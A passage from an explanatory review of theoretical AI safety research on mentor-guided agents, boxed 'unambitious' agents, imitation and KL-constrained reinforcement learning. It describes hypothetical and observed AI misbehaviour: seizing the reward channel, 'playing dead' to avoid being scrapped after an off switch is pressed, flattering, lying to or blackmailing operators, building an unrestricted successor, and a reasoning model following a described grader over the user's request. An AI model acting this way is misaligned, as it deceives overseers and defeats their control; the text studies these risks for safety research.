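Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the planner itself cautious. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs (this β is a fixed setting, unlike Mentee's). It then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

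$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where 𝓜^β is the set of models it kept and V is the value of policy π in model ν. Suppose the agent has three models and can take a shortcut or its usual route.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

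AIXI takes the shortcut because its expected value is 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the usual route. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B. The worst result is 0.2 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the usual route, so it takes the usual route. With β at 0.98, it also has to consider C, and the worst result is 0 for both routes. The mentor acts when no policy has a worst result above zero, so the mentor acts in this case.

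The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. At each step, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, for example, the agent defers 15 percent of the time when the mentor's advantage is 0.3.

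Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. It also has a safety guarantee for any event *E* that has never happened, such as a fire in the laboratory. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until *E* happens and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before *E* can distinguish the two. While μ_E is among the models the agent considers, the worst-case reward from causing *E* is 0, so the agent either picks another action or lets the mentor act.

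Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause *E* is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where *w*(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. If that weight is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1 percent. A long period in which the mentor picks every action would help, because it would raise the weight of both μ and μ_E before the agent took over. If the weight rose to one in a thousand, β could be 0.99999.

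Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works similarly. It keeps AIXI on a fixed policy by making it expect hell if it departs from that policy. The pessimistic agent has the same kind of expectation about every unprecedented event, but it can learn from the mentor that some events are harmless. Its designers don't have to define *E*, only to include world-models complex enough to detect it. This requires that some program can check for *E* within set limits on time and memory.

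The guarantee also removes one reason to seize the reward channel. AIXI might try to seize it if it had a 99 percent chance of success. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would assign a worst-case value of zero to controlling its own reward, because that has never happened before, as long as a program within the limits can detect the event.

But the pessimistic agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1. An observer who suspects a small bias towards heads eventually becomes 99 percent sure of it, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

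But "the observer has become 99 percent sure" is also an event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent should avoid being the first to cause it. Both theorems hold because the safety guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. The agent can choose heads until one more would convince the observer, and the mentor can then toss the last head. A harmful event could happen the same way if the agent prepared everything and the mentor, acting normally, took the final step.

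### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent both compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. An agent already in a trap can still meet these guarantees, as it can with strong asymptotic optimality. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, comparing the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts separately from the same initial state. An agent that enters a trap on the first day therefore loses reward for the rest of the period.

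Plaut and colleagues' agent could encounter infinitely many states, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They represent each state as a point in *n*-dimensional space and assume that the mentor's action in one state is almost as good in a nearby one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable representation would have to place these two cases far apart.

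The agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked the mentor and received the predicted answer. If that state is too far away, the agent asks again and follows the answer. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

Suppose there is one dimension and the agent runs for a million steps. It asks the mentor whenever the nearest matching state is more than 0.001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks at random about 32,000 times and predicts the mentor's action wrongly about 32 times. Each wrong prediction adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of a catastrophe, because the mentor took the same action in a state within 0.001 of the current one. The total added risk is therefore at most about 3 percent. A catastrophe can lose at most a million units of reward, so the expected loss is at most about 32,000.

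In general, both the regret and the number of requests over *T* steps grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Both therefore grow more slowly than time, and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient, though very slowly in more than a few dimensions. After a million steps, this formula gives 3 percent of *T* for one dimension, 53 percent for ten and 93 percent for a hundred. With ten dimensions, reaching 1 percent would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

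They also assume that the agent observes the full state, knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and measures distances between states perfectly. The last assumption amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

This agent never uses its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has no motive to tamper with the reward channel. But it also cannot discover that some other action would earn more. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor.

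### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen returned to environments as general as AIXI's with an agent they call Golden Handcuffs. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes environments that give rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number the designers choose. A mentor takes over whenever the best plan the agent can find has an expected value of −1 or less, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

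Suppose the agent thinks that, whatever it does, it has a probability *p* of receiving −*L* forever, and that it will otherwise receive 1 forever. Its value is then

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p\,L = 1 - p\,(L+1),$$

which is −1 or less when *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 99, a 2 percent chance of −99 forever is enough to bring in the mentor. If everything else paid only 0.5, 1.5 percent would be enough.

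The negative rewards also affect the planner when the mentor isn't in charge. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step by obeying and could earn 1 by seizing the reward channel. With *L* = 99, it won't seize the channel if it assigns more than a 0.1 percent chance to getting −99 forever as a result. This caution still comes from the planner's incentive to maximise reward. If every option looked terrible, the planner alone would take the least bad one, but the rule gives the choice to the mentor.

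An agent this cautious would explore very little, so mentors explore instead. At step *t*, a mentor period begins with probability *t* to the power of −1/3, which is 10 percent at step 1,000, 1 percent at step one million and 0.1 percent at step one billion. If the agent has several mentors, it picks one at random. The periods also get longer, in proportion to the logarithm of *t*.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of time mentors are in charge tends to zero. For an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99, which looks about 100 steps ahead, their bound allows exploratory periods to fill up to 7 percent of the first trillion steps.

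Takeovers for safety have a fixed limit. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or less, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The number is finite because the agent raises a false alarm only when it gives real weight to negative rewards. When those rewards don't arrive, its beliefs shift towards the true environment. With *L* = 99, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 million steps.

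Their performance theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, again from the agent's current position. For any ε above zero, the expected number of steps in the first *T* at which the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's by at least ε grows more slowly than *T* to the power of 2/3 + ε. The proof first bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, but with very large constants. In the same example, with a single mentor, this bound exceeds *T*, and is therefore uninformative, until about 10²² steps. That number grows roughly with the sixth power of *L*, so a tenfold increase in *L* makes it about a million times larger.

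### Why simple catastrophes trigger the mentor

The safety theorem depends on stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at its end without being given the history's length. A program that stops at the first red light is short, so a history that ends there has low stopping complexity, even if it is a million steps long. A history that ends at an unremarkable moment usually has high stopping complexity, because the program has to specify the time step.

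The stopping probability M_stop(*h*) is the chance that a random program halts exactly at the end of history *h*. It is at least 2^(−stopping complexity), because the shortest such program alone contributes that much.

Now take any program that has predicted the history correctly so far, and any program that halts at the present moment. A fixed piece of code, say *c* bits long, can join them into an environment that copies the first program until the second one halts, and then pays −*L* forever. Nothing the agent has seen counts against these joined programs, because their predictions differ from the original ones only from now on. They therefore give "−*L* forever, starting now" a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ M_stop(*h*), whatever policy the agent follows, and the value of the agent's best plan is at most

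$$1 - (L+1)\,2^{-c}\,M_{\text{stop}}(h).$$

This is −1 or less once M_stop(*h*) reaches 2^(*c* + 1)/(*L* + 1), so a moment that is easy enough to single out always triggers the mentor.

The same calculation applies to the history with a proposed action added at the end. If the action would complete an easily described event, the action's value is −1 or less. Whenever the planner is in charge, its best action has a value above −1, so it picks that action and does not complete the event.

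If a program of K(*E*) bits can recognise a catastrophe *E*, then "stop the first time *E* happens" takes only a constant number of bits more. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant *C*, the planner never causes *E* before a mentor has. As with the pessimistic agent, nobody has to write *E* down, but the designers do have to guess how long its description is. If K(*E*) + *C* is 20 bits, *L* has to be about a million, and a chance of about two in a million of −*L* forever brings in the mentor. At 100 bits, *L* is about 10³⁰. A program that recognised an injured person from raw camera images could easily need thousands of bits.

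Setting *L* above the minimum gives extra protection, because the mentors must then cause *E* more than once before the planner can. If *L* is 1,024 times the minimum, they must cause it 37 times first.

With a large *L*, the agent can also hand over control at one of Hutter's "magic numbers", such as step 1,048,576, even if nothing is happening.

### Where the guarantees stop

The table compares the five agents but leaves out the constants, which are often large enough to make the results useless over any realistic lifetime.

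| Agent | When the mentor acts | Main result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent | Under some remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the planned action | Regret against the best policy grows like *H*^(3/4), delegations like *H*^(1/4) | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; an ε-sane advisor |
| Mentee | At random, more often when there is more to learn | Eventually matches or beats the mentor; deferral tends to zero | The true world and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses; safe exploration needs a safe mentor |
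| Pessimistic agent | Every plan has a worst case of zero, or the mentor looks much better | The same as Mentee, and it is probably never the first to cause a given event | Real rewards stay above a positive minimum; a program can detect the event within set limits |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | The state is unfamiliar, or at random | Regret against the mentor and requests both grow more slowly than time | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states; perfect measurement of distance |
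| Golden Handcuffs | The best plan is worth −1 or less, or at random | Approaches or beats its best mentor; never the first to cause a simple event if *L* is large enough | Real rewards are never negative; mentors never cause the catastrophe |

No computer can run Golden Handcuffs, and no program can always determine whether its value has fallen to −1. The pessimistic agent avoids the second problem by considering only events that a program can check within set limits, but Cohen and Hutter expect it to be practical only with a very simple class of world-models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that engineers can approximate their agent with neural networks, but acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether the trade-off between safety and performance is acceptable.

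Both safety theorems guarantee that the agent won't be the first to cause an event, so they help only if the mentors never cause it themselves. A mentor who is safe when working alone might still cause it after taking over halfway through something the planner started. Similarly, a surgeon who would never begin a certain operation might have to finish one that someone else began. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they take over after other policies have acted.

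Stopping complexity also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. "The agent has cured this disease" may be as easy to describe as "the agent has spread this disease", and a large enough *L* keeps the planner from being the first to do either. The agent can still do better than its mentors in small ways, as the pessimistic agent does by choosing heads more often. But if the mentors have never won a game against a grandmaster, a large enough *L* prevents the planner from making the first winning move. More capable mentors would help, but the designers would then have to show that those mentors were safe. Blocking such firsts seems to be the design's most serious drawback, because people mostly want a superhuman agent for things that no mentor can do.

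The planner might also build a second agent that lacks the rule. A mentor who then took control of the first agent might be unable to stop the second. Building a successor is an event, so in principle a large enough *L* would prevent the agent from building the first one. But a successor can be a program, a contract or instructions to another machine, and describing all these forms may take many bits. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem for future work.

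Golden Handcuffs predicts that its rule will be more robust than giving an agent an off switch and having it plan as if the switch did nothing. Such an agent might learn that its operators will scrap it if it keeps moving after they press the switch. It would then "play dead" to avoid being scrapped, and might try to persuade people or gain power so that it no longer had to play dead. The Golden Handcuffs rule needs no outside signal, because the agent's own estimate of its future reward determines when the mentor takes over.

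This also means that the mentor can't take over on request. A person who sees a danger that the agent considers unlikely has to wait for a random mentor period, and could then use it to shut the agent down. There will always be another period, because the probabilities of one starting at each step add up to infinity. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, may stop delegating for good. But the average wait grows from about 100 steps after a million steps to 1,000 after a billion and 10,000 after a trillion, and the planner stays in charge during the wait.

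## Can the motive to control the teacher be removed?

Designers can weaken the motive to take over the reward channel, but each method they have proposed also limits what the agent can do. They can make the agent ignore everything after the next few hours, give it feedback it can't gain from corrupting, or have it copy the teacher instead of maximising reward.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every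 remaining exchange in the episode before the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward. Suppose an episode has 100 exchanges and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.9 from each. After 40 exchanges, it works out how to persuade the operator to build something outside that would seize the reward channel. If the operator leaves immediately, BoMAI loses the 54 units of reward it expected from the remaining 60 exchanges. If the operator leaves after the episode ends, BoMAI neither loses nor gains anything, because it has already received all the rewards it counts. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious" because power over the outside world is of no use to it.

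This affects BoMAI's behaviour only if BoMAI believes it, and BoMAI learns its beliefs from experience. The rewards from a finished episode are stored in the computer's memory, where somebody could still change them. BoMAI might consider the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the truth does, as the camera hypothesis did. If BoMAI believed this hypothesis, it would have a reason to recruit the operator.

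### A penalty on memory

Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program with two notepads. During an episode, the program can write only on a small one. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited one but can't output any rewards. A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, then work out what happened there on the unlimited notepad afterwards. If a model makes this episode's rewards depend on the outside effects of BoMAI's actions, it has to work out those effects before it outputs the rewards, so it should need more space on the small notepad.

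Each extra cell on the small notepad multiplies a model's prior weight by β, a number below 1 that the designers choose. With β at 0.1, a model that needs 50 more cells than its rival starts with 10⁻⁵⁰ times the rival's weight. That ratio stays the same as long as both models predict BoMAI's observations equally well. BoMAI also plans with only the most probable model, so, unlike in AIXI, an unlikely hypothesis can't affect its choices, however high the stakes.

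A human mentor, who isn't the operator, chooses the actions in some episodes. As with Mentee, the mentor takes over more often when BoMAI expects to learn more. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the mentor controls episode *i*, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

As before, η sets how readily the agent calls the mentor, and Ent(*w*) is the entropy of the agent's prior. The denominator multiplies the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. If the right side were 100, *p*ᵢ would be 10 percent or more in at most 10,000 episodes on average. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

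The safety theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" models approaches 1. In a benign model, BoMAI's actions can't affect the episode's rewards through the outside world. The theorem doesn't specify when BoMAI will reach this point or how small β must be. Lowering β also weakens the other guarantee, the bound on mentor episodes. If an accurate model of the room needs 1,000 cells, a β of 0.1 gives it a prior weight of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That weight is in the bound's denominator, so the bound becomes far too large to be useful.

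The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for the memory assumption in ten simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. For each task, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot on rough ground. But the same robot on easier ground needed only 400 units, even though the number of variables was the same. The networks also only had to choose actions, not model the world. The results are thin support for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues present them only as a sign that people could test it.

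*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* offers an informal argument about the period before BoMAI settles on a benign model. It is easy to learn that reward stops once the door opens, and the mentor can teach this early by opening the door. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside. The argument sounds plausible, but BoMAI acts fully on its leading model even when that model is wrong.

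### What the operator still has to fear

BoMAI's motive to control the outside world disappears, but its motive to control the operator remains. Within an episode, it does best by getting the operator to enter a reward of 1 every time, whether through good work, flattery or lies. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI only has to give one that looks correct to the operator.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues that this isn't dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. People who discover a faulty solution could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and so become better judges with each episode. This works if they discover the fault before it does lasting harm. BoMAI has no reason to warn them of a hidden danger in a drug it designs, though it has no reason to put one there either.

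Blackmail is the more serious worry. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, even though its reward wouldn't depend on whether the damage happened. The paper argues that BoMAI can affect the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That is a good answer to an open threat, but it doesn't prevent the operator from carrying out BoMAI's plan without realising it.

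The room also restricts what BoMAI can do. It can only produce text that a person can judge before the door opens. It can't run a factory or learn from a five-year trial whose results arrive after the episode. Cohen and colleagues still expect it to do far better than people at such tasks, because people don't learn everything they could from what they observe. They suggest that, given enough data on cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor knew little about the disease. But no computer could run BoMAI, because it has to consider models of the entire world.

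### Feedback that isn't worth corrupting

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning lets the agent act in the world but treats reward as evidence about what the teacher values. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its teacher values a tidy desk. If it tidies the desk and the teacher responds honestly, it should expect a 60 percent chance of a reward of 1. If it presses the reward button itself, it is certain of that reward. A naive version would press the button and then take the reward as evidence that the teacher was pleased.

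Everitt and Hutter therefore forbid any action for which the agent's predicted rewards differ from those implied by its beliefs about the teacher's values. Pressing the button fails this test because the two figures differ, at 100 and 60 percent. The agent can't expect an action that passes to shift its beliefs about the teacher in a convenient direction, so it chooses based on what it already thinks the teacher values.

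The designers have to supply a list of things the teacher might value, with probabilities, and a correct account of how honest rewards depend on them. Wyeth (2026), in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, doubts that anyone can write such an account correctly. Even "the person at this terminal" is a risky definition of the teacher, because a machine that seized the terminal would fit it. The agent also has to foresee what the button does, or the test won't rule out pressing it. The test can also exclude honest work. If the teacher overlooks a tidy desk one time in ten and the designers didn't allow for this, tidying brings a reward 54 percent of the time instead of the 60 percent they expected, and the test excludes it.

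DeepMind researchers including Everitt proposed decoupled approval, in which the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out the first and asks the teacher to rate the second. The rating makes the second action more or less likely in future.

Suppose the agent works honestly half the time and tampers half the time. The teacher rates honest work at 0.7 and tampering at 0, but tampering sets the recorded rating to 1.

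| Action | Average recorded rating if the teacher rates the action carried out | Average recorded rating with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

An agent trained on ordinary feedback learns to tamper with it. Under decoupled approval, tampering raises the ratings of honest work and tampering alike, so honest work still gets the higher rating. This assumes that the effect of tampering doesn't depend on which action the teacher is rating. A hack that gave full marks only to tampering would defeat the method. The advantage of honest work also shrinks as tampering becomes more common, and one permanent hack would remove it.

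The teacher has to rate actions that the agent hasn't carried out, so the agent can learn only strategies whose merit the teacher recognises in advance. The protection also comes from the learning rule, because an agent like AIXI, which plans for high future ratings, would still have a reason to corrupt them.

Developers can also rate a model's individual reasoning steps. Wyeth thinks this could avoid giving the model a long-term motive to seize the reward, but doubts that this method alone could train a powerful reasoner. If developers add a reward for results, they encourage reasoning that looks virtuous but still games the results.

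### Copying the teacher

An imitator predicts what a person would do and then does it, so it has no reward to protect. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly. Better training should make such a failure less likely.

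One objection is that nobody knows what people would do with the power to dominate everyone else, because nobody has had it. Some would surely use it. The argument therefore relies partly on imitators not becoming far more capable than the people they copy.

Cohen and Hutter answer six published arguments that imitators are dangerous, most of which involve a part of the program taking over the whole. In one, Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, and that a subroutine making those choices has the goal of accurate prediction, which it could best pursue by taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine needs a model of what its choices affect, and that the simplest model that fits its experience covers only the calculation up to the next prediction. A model in which its choices also affect the Earth would need extra rules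 for effects it has never observed.

This is consistent with their argument about the camera, where they expected an agent to consider a more complicated hypothesis about its reward. That agent acts in the world and has to model cameras and computers to do its job, while the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation.

In an argument adapted from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a subroutine with its own goal imitates people well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues the goal once people use the system. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the subroutine only approves the output of another part of the system, which does the imitating. They argue that "a rock could do that," so training should replace the subroutine with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

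Their other replies are shorter:

- Christiano's simulators, from the argument about malign priors, would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing. A program that picks the world directly, without the simulators, is simpler.
- An imitator that continues a story about a machine taking over the world will write what a human author would, and human authors don't know how to do it.
- An imitator that simulates a person's planning produces a plan, but nothing in the simulation carries it out.
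- David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal perfectly" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a good predictor can tell the two apart, because no person has ever planned that way.

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, agrees that some safe form of imitation should exist but suspects that imitation with huge neural networks isn't safe by default. Predicting a person can be harder than simulating one, because a simulated person only has to act, while a predictor has to assign a probability to each possible action. This may require a predictor more capable than the person it imitates. Wyeth suggests making prediction easier by giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity, then supplying older and older recordings as it improves. The finished imitator would work like a gradual upload of that person.

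An imitator would also inherit the faults of the person it copies. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that a faithful copy of a ruthless executive would be a disaster, and Wyeth proposed copying many people so that the copies could restrain one another. Wyeth also expects a copy to drift away from the original's values unless it keeps studying them. An imitator may or may not, therefore, follow the orders of the teacher who trains it.

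Imitation also limits ability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and usually beats people only by doing what they do faster and more consistently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests going a little further by predicting people who don't exist yet, but this still can't exceed what some conceivable human could do. Wyeth expects copies that run faster on more hardware to be moderately superhuman, but with a "significant alignment tax" compared with ordinary training. Cohen and Hutter prefer their pessimistic agent to an imitator because it might greatly outperform its mentor, but they have only informal arguments for this beyond a toy case.

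### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

A common compromise is to let an agent maximise reward but keep its behaviour close to an imitator's. Developers have trained many language models this way. They train a model to predict human text, then reward it for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from the original predictor. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. To calculate it, one divides the agent's probability of taking each action by the imitator's, takes the logarithm, and averages over the actions the agent takes. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do with probability *p*, the divergence is ln(1/*p*) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times. No limit, however high, allows something the imitator would never do, because the divergence is then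 infinite.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail because the imitator is only a model of the person. Suppose a person would never unplug the reward camera, but an imitator with limited data puts the chance at one in 1,000. An agent that always unplugs the camera then diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

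Their theorem makes this precise for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. For any program that predicts the person well and any event that has never happened, another program makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts that the person will start maximising reward. These are like the programs in which a teacher is reliable until cycle *N*, and data from before the event can't count against them. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event and the reward, search for a rewarding policy and set a target for it. If that takes 30 bits, the imitator gives about a billionth of its weight to a sudden change in the person's behaviour. An agent can then wait for the event and pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life, while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 21 nats.

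More training data helps very little. With more data, the agent must wait for a more complicated event, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and the agent played a teacher who earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came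 when the agent first switched to silence, and staying silent added almost none. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher with less reward training.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
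|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats from real people. The experiment shows a reward maximiser finding a simple, unhuman habit to which the imitator still gave some probability. That habit was rude rather than dangerous, and the experiment didn't test whether strategies for near-maximal reward are generally simple. The result also qualifies Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation, because a reward maximiser can seek out a habit so improbable under the imitator that the imitator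 itself would almost never act on it.

### Using the lowest estimate

The proposed repair uses a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to ask for help when it is unsure. It keeps a list of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

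| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary average | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Turn right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Unplug the camera | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask the person | – | – | – | – | 0.2 |

An agent that has to stay close to the ordinary average of the models' estimates can unplug the camera if it is allowed to deviate by about 3.4 nats. If it has to stay close to their lowest estimates, no limit is large enough to let it do so. As long as the true model of the person is on the list, the lowest estimate for an action can't exceed its true probability, so an agent within 10 nats of an imitator that uses the lowest estimates is also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

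To be 99 percent sure that the true model always stays on the list, the designers have to keep models with very little weight. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, they can drop a model only when it has less than about one hundred-millionth of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. The models on a longer list disagree more, so the agent asks for help more often. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare, but somebody has to be available to answer them until then.

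Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several neural networks could stand in for the list, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may prevent an agent from fully using superhuman abilities, and they aim only for "decently-superhuman performance".

The constraint also permits anything that people do fairly often. If one in 20 of the people an agent learned from always flattered their teachers for better marks, the agent could do the same in every lesson and use about 3 nats of the constraint's limit in total.

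## Do trained AI systems side with the instructor or with the grader?

When an instruction and the reward favour different actions, AIXI takes the rewarded action as soon as it has learned how the grader works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 doing the same. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4.

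They cherry-picked that transcript, so on its own it is only an anecdote.

### Is AIXI a model of trained networks?

In reinforcement learning, a network attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody writes an aim into the network, so if it has one, it is a by-product of these adjustments.

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest viewing AIXI as an idealisation of the simplicity bias of large networks, and cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 on that bias. A network with this bias tends to learn simple patterns that fit its data, much as the universal prior gives more weight to short programs. Genewein and colleagues describe a scale that runs from human-level systems through superintelligence to AIXI, so AIXI may describe later systems better than present ones. Wyeth studies AIXI because people find it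 hard to fool themselves that it is friendly. That makes it a suitably cautious model, but it isn't evidence that networks resemble AIXI.

The simplicity bias supports only half of the comparison with AIXI, which prefers simple hypotheses when it predicts and then maximises reward. A network could do the first without the second. The bias may even favour an aim other than reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right, which is a simpler rule than finding the coin.

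In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a circuit that makes a network more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit, even though it contains nothing about reward. But training would equally strengthen a circuit that favours whatever action the network expects to be rewarded. Turner's argument therefore shows that trained agents don't necessarily come to want reward, but it doesn't rule out that they will.

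Some trained agents don't maximise reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with small agents whose reward depended on keeping certain internal needs satisfied. An easy action reset those needs. The agents learned to keep taking it and stopped solving their task, although solving the task would have earned them more reward. An AIXI that knew its options would have solved the task. The agents' failure to maximise their own reward looks like reward hacking to an observer.

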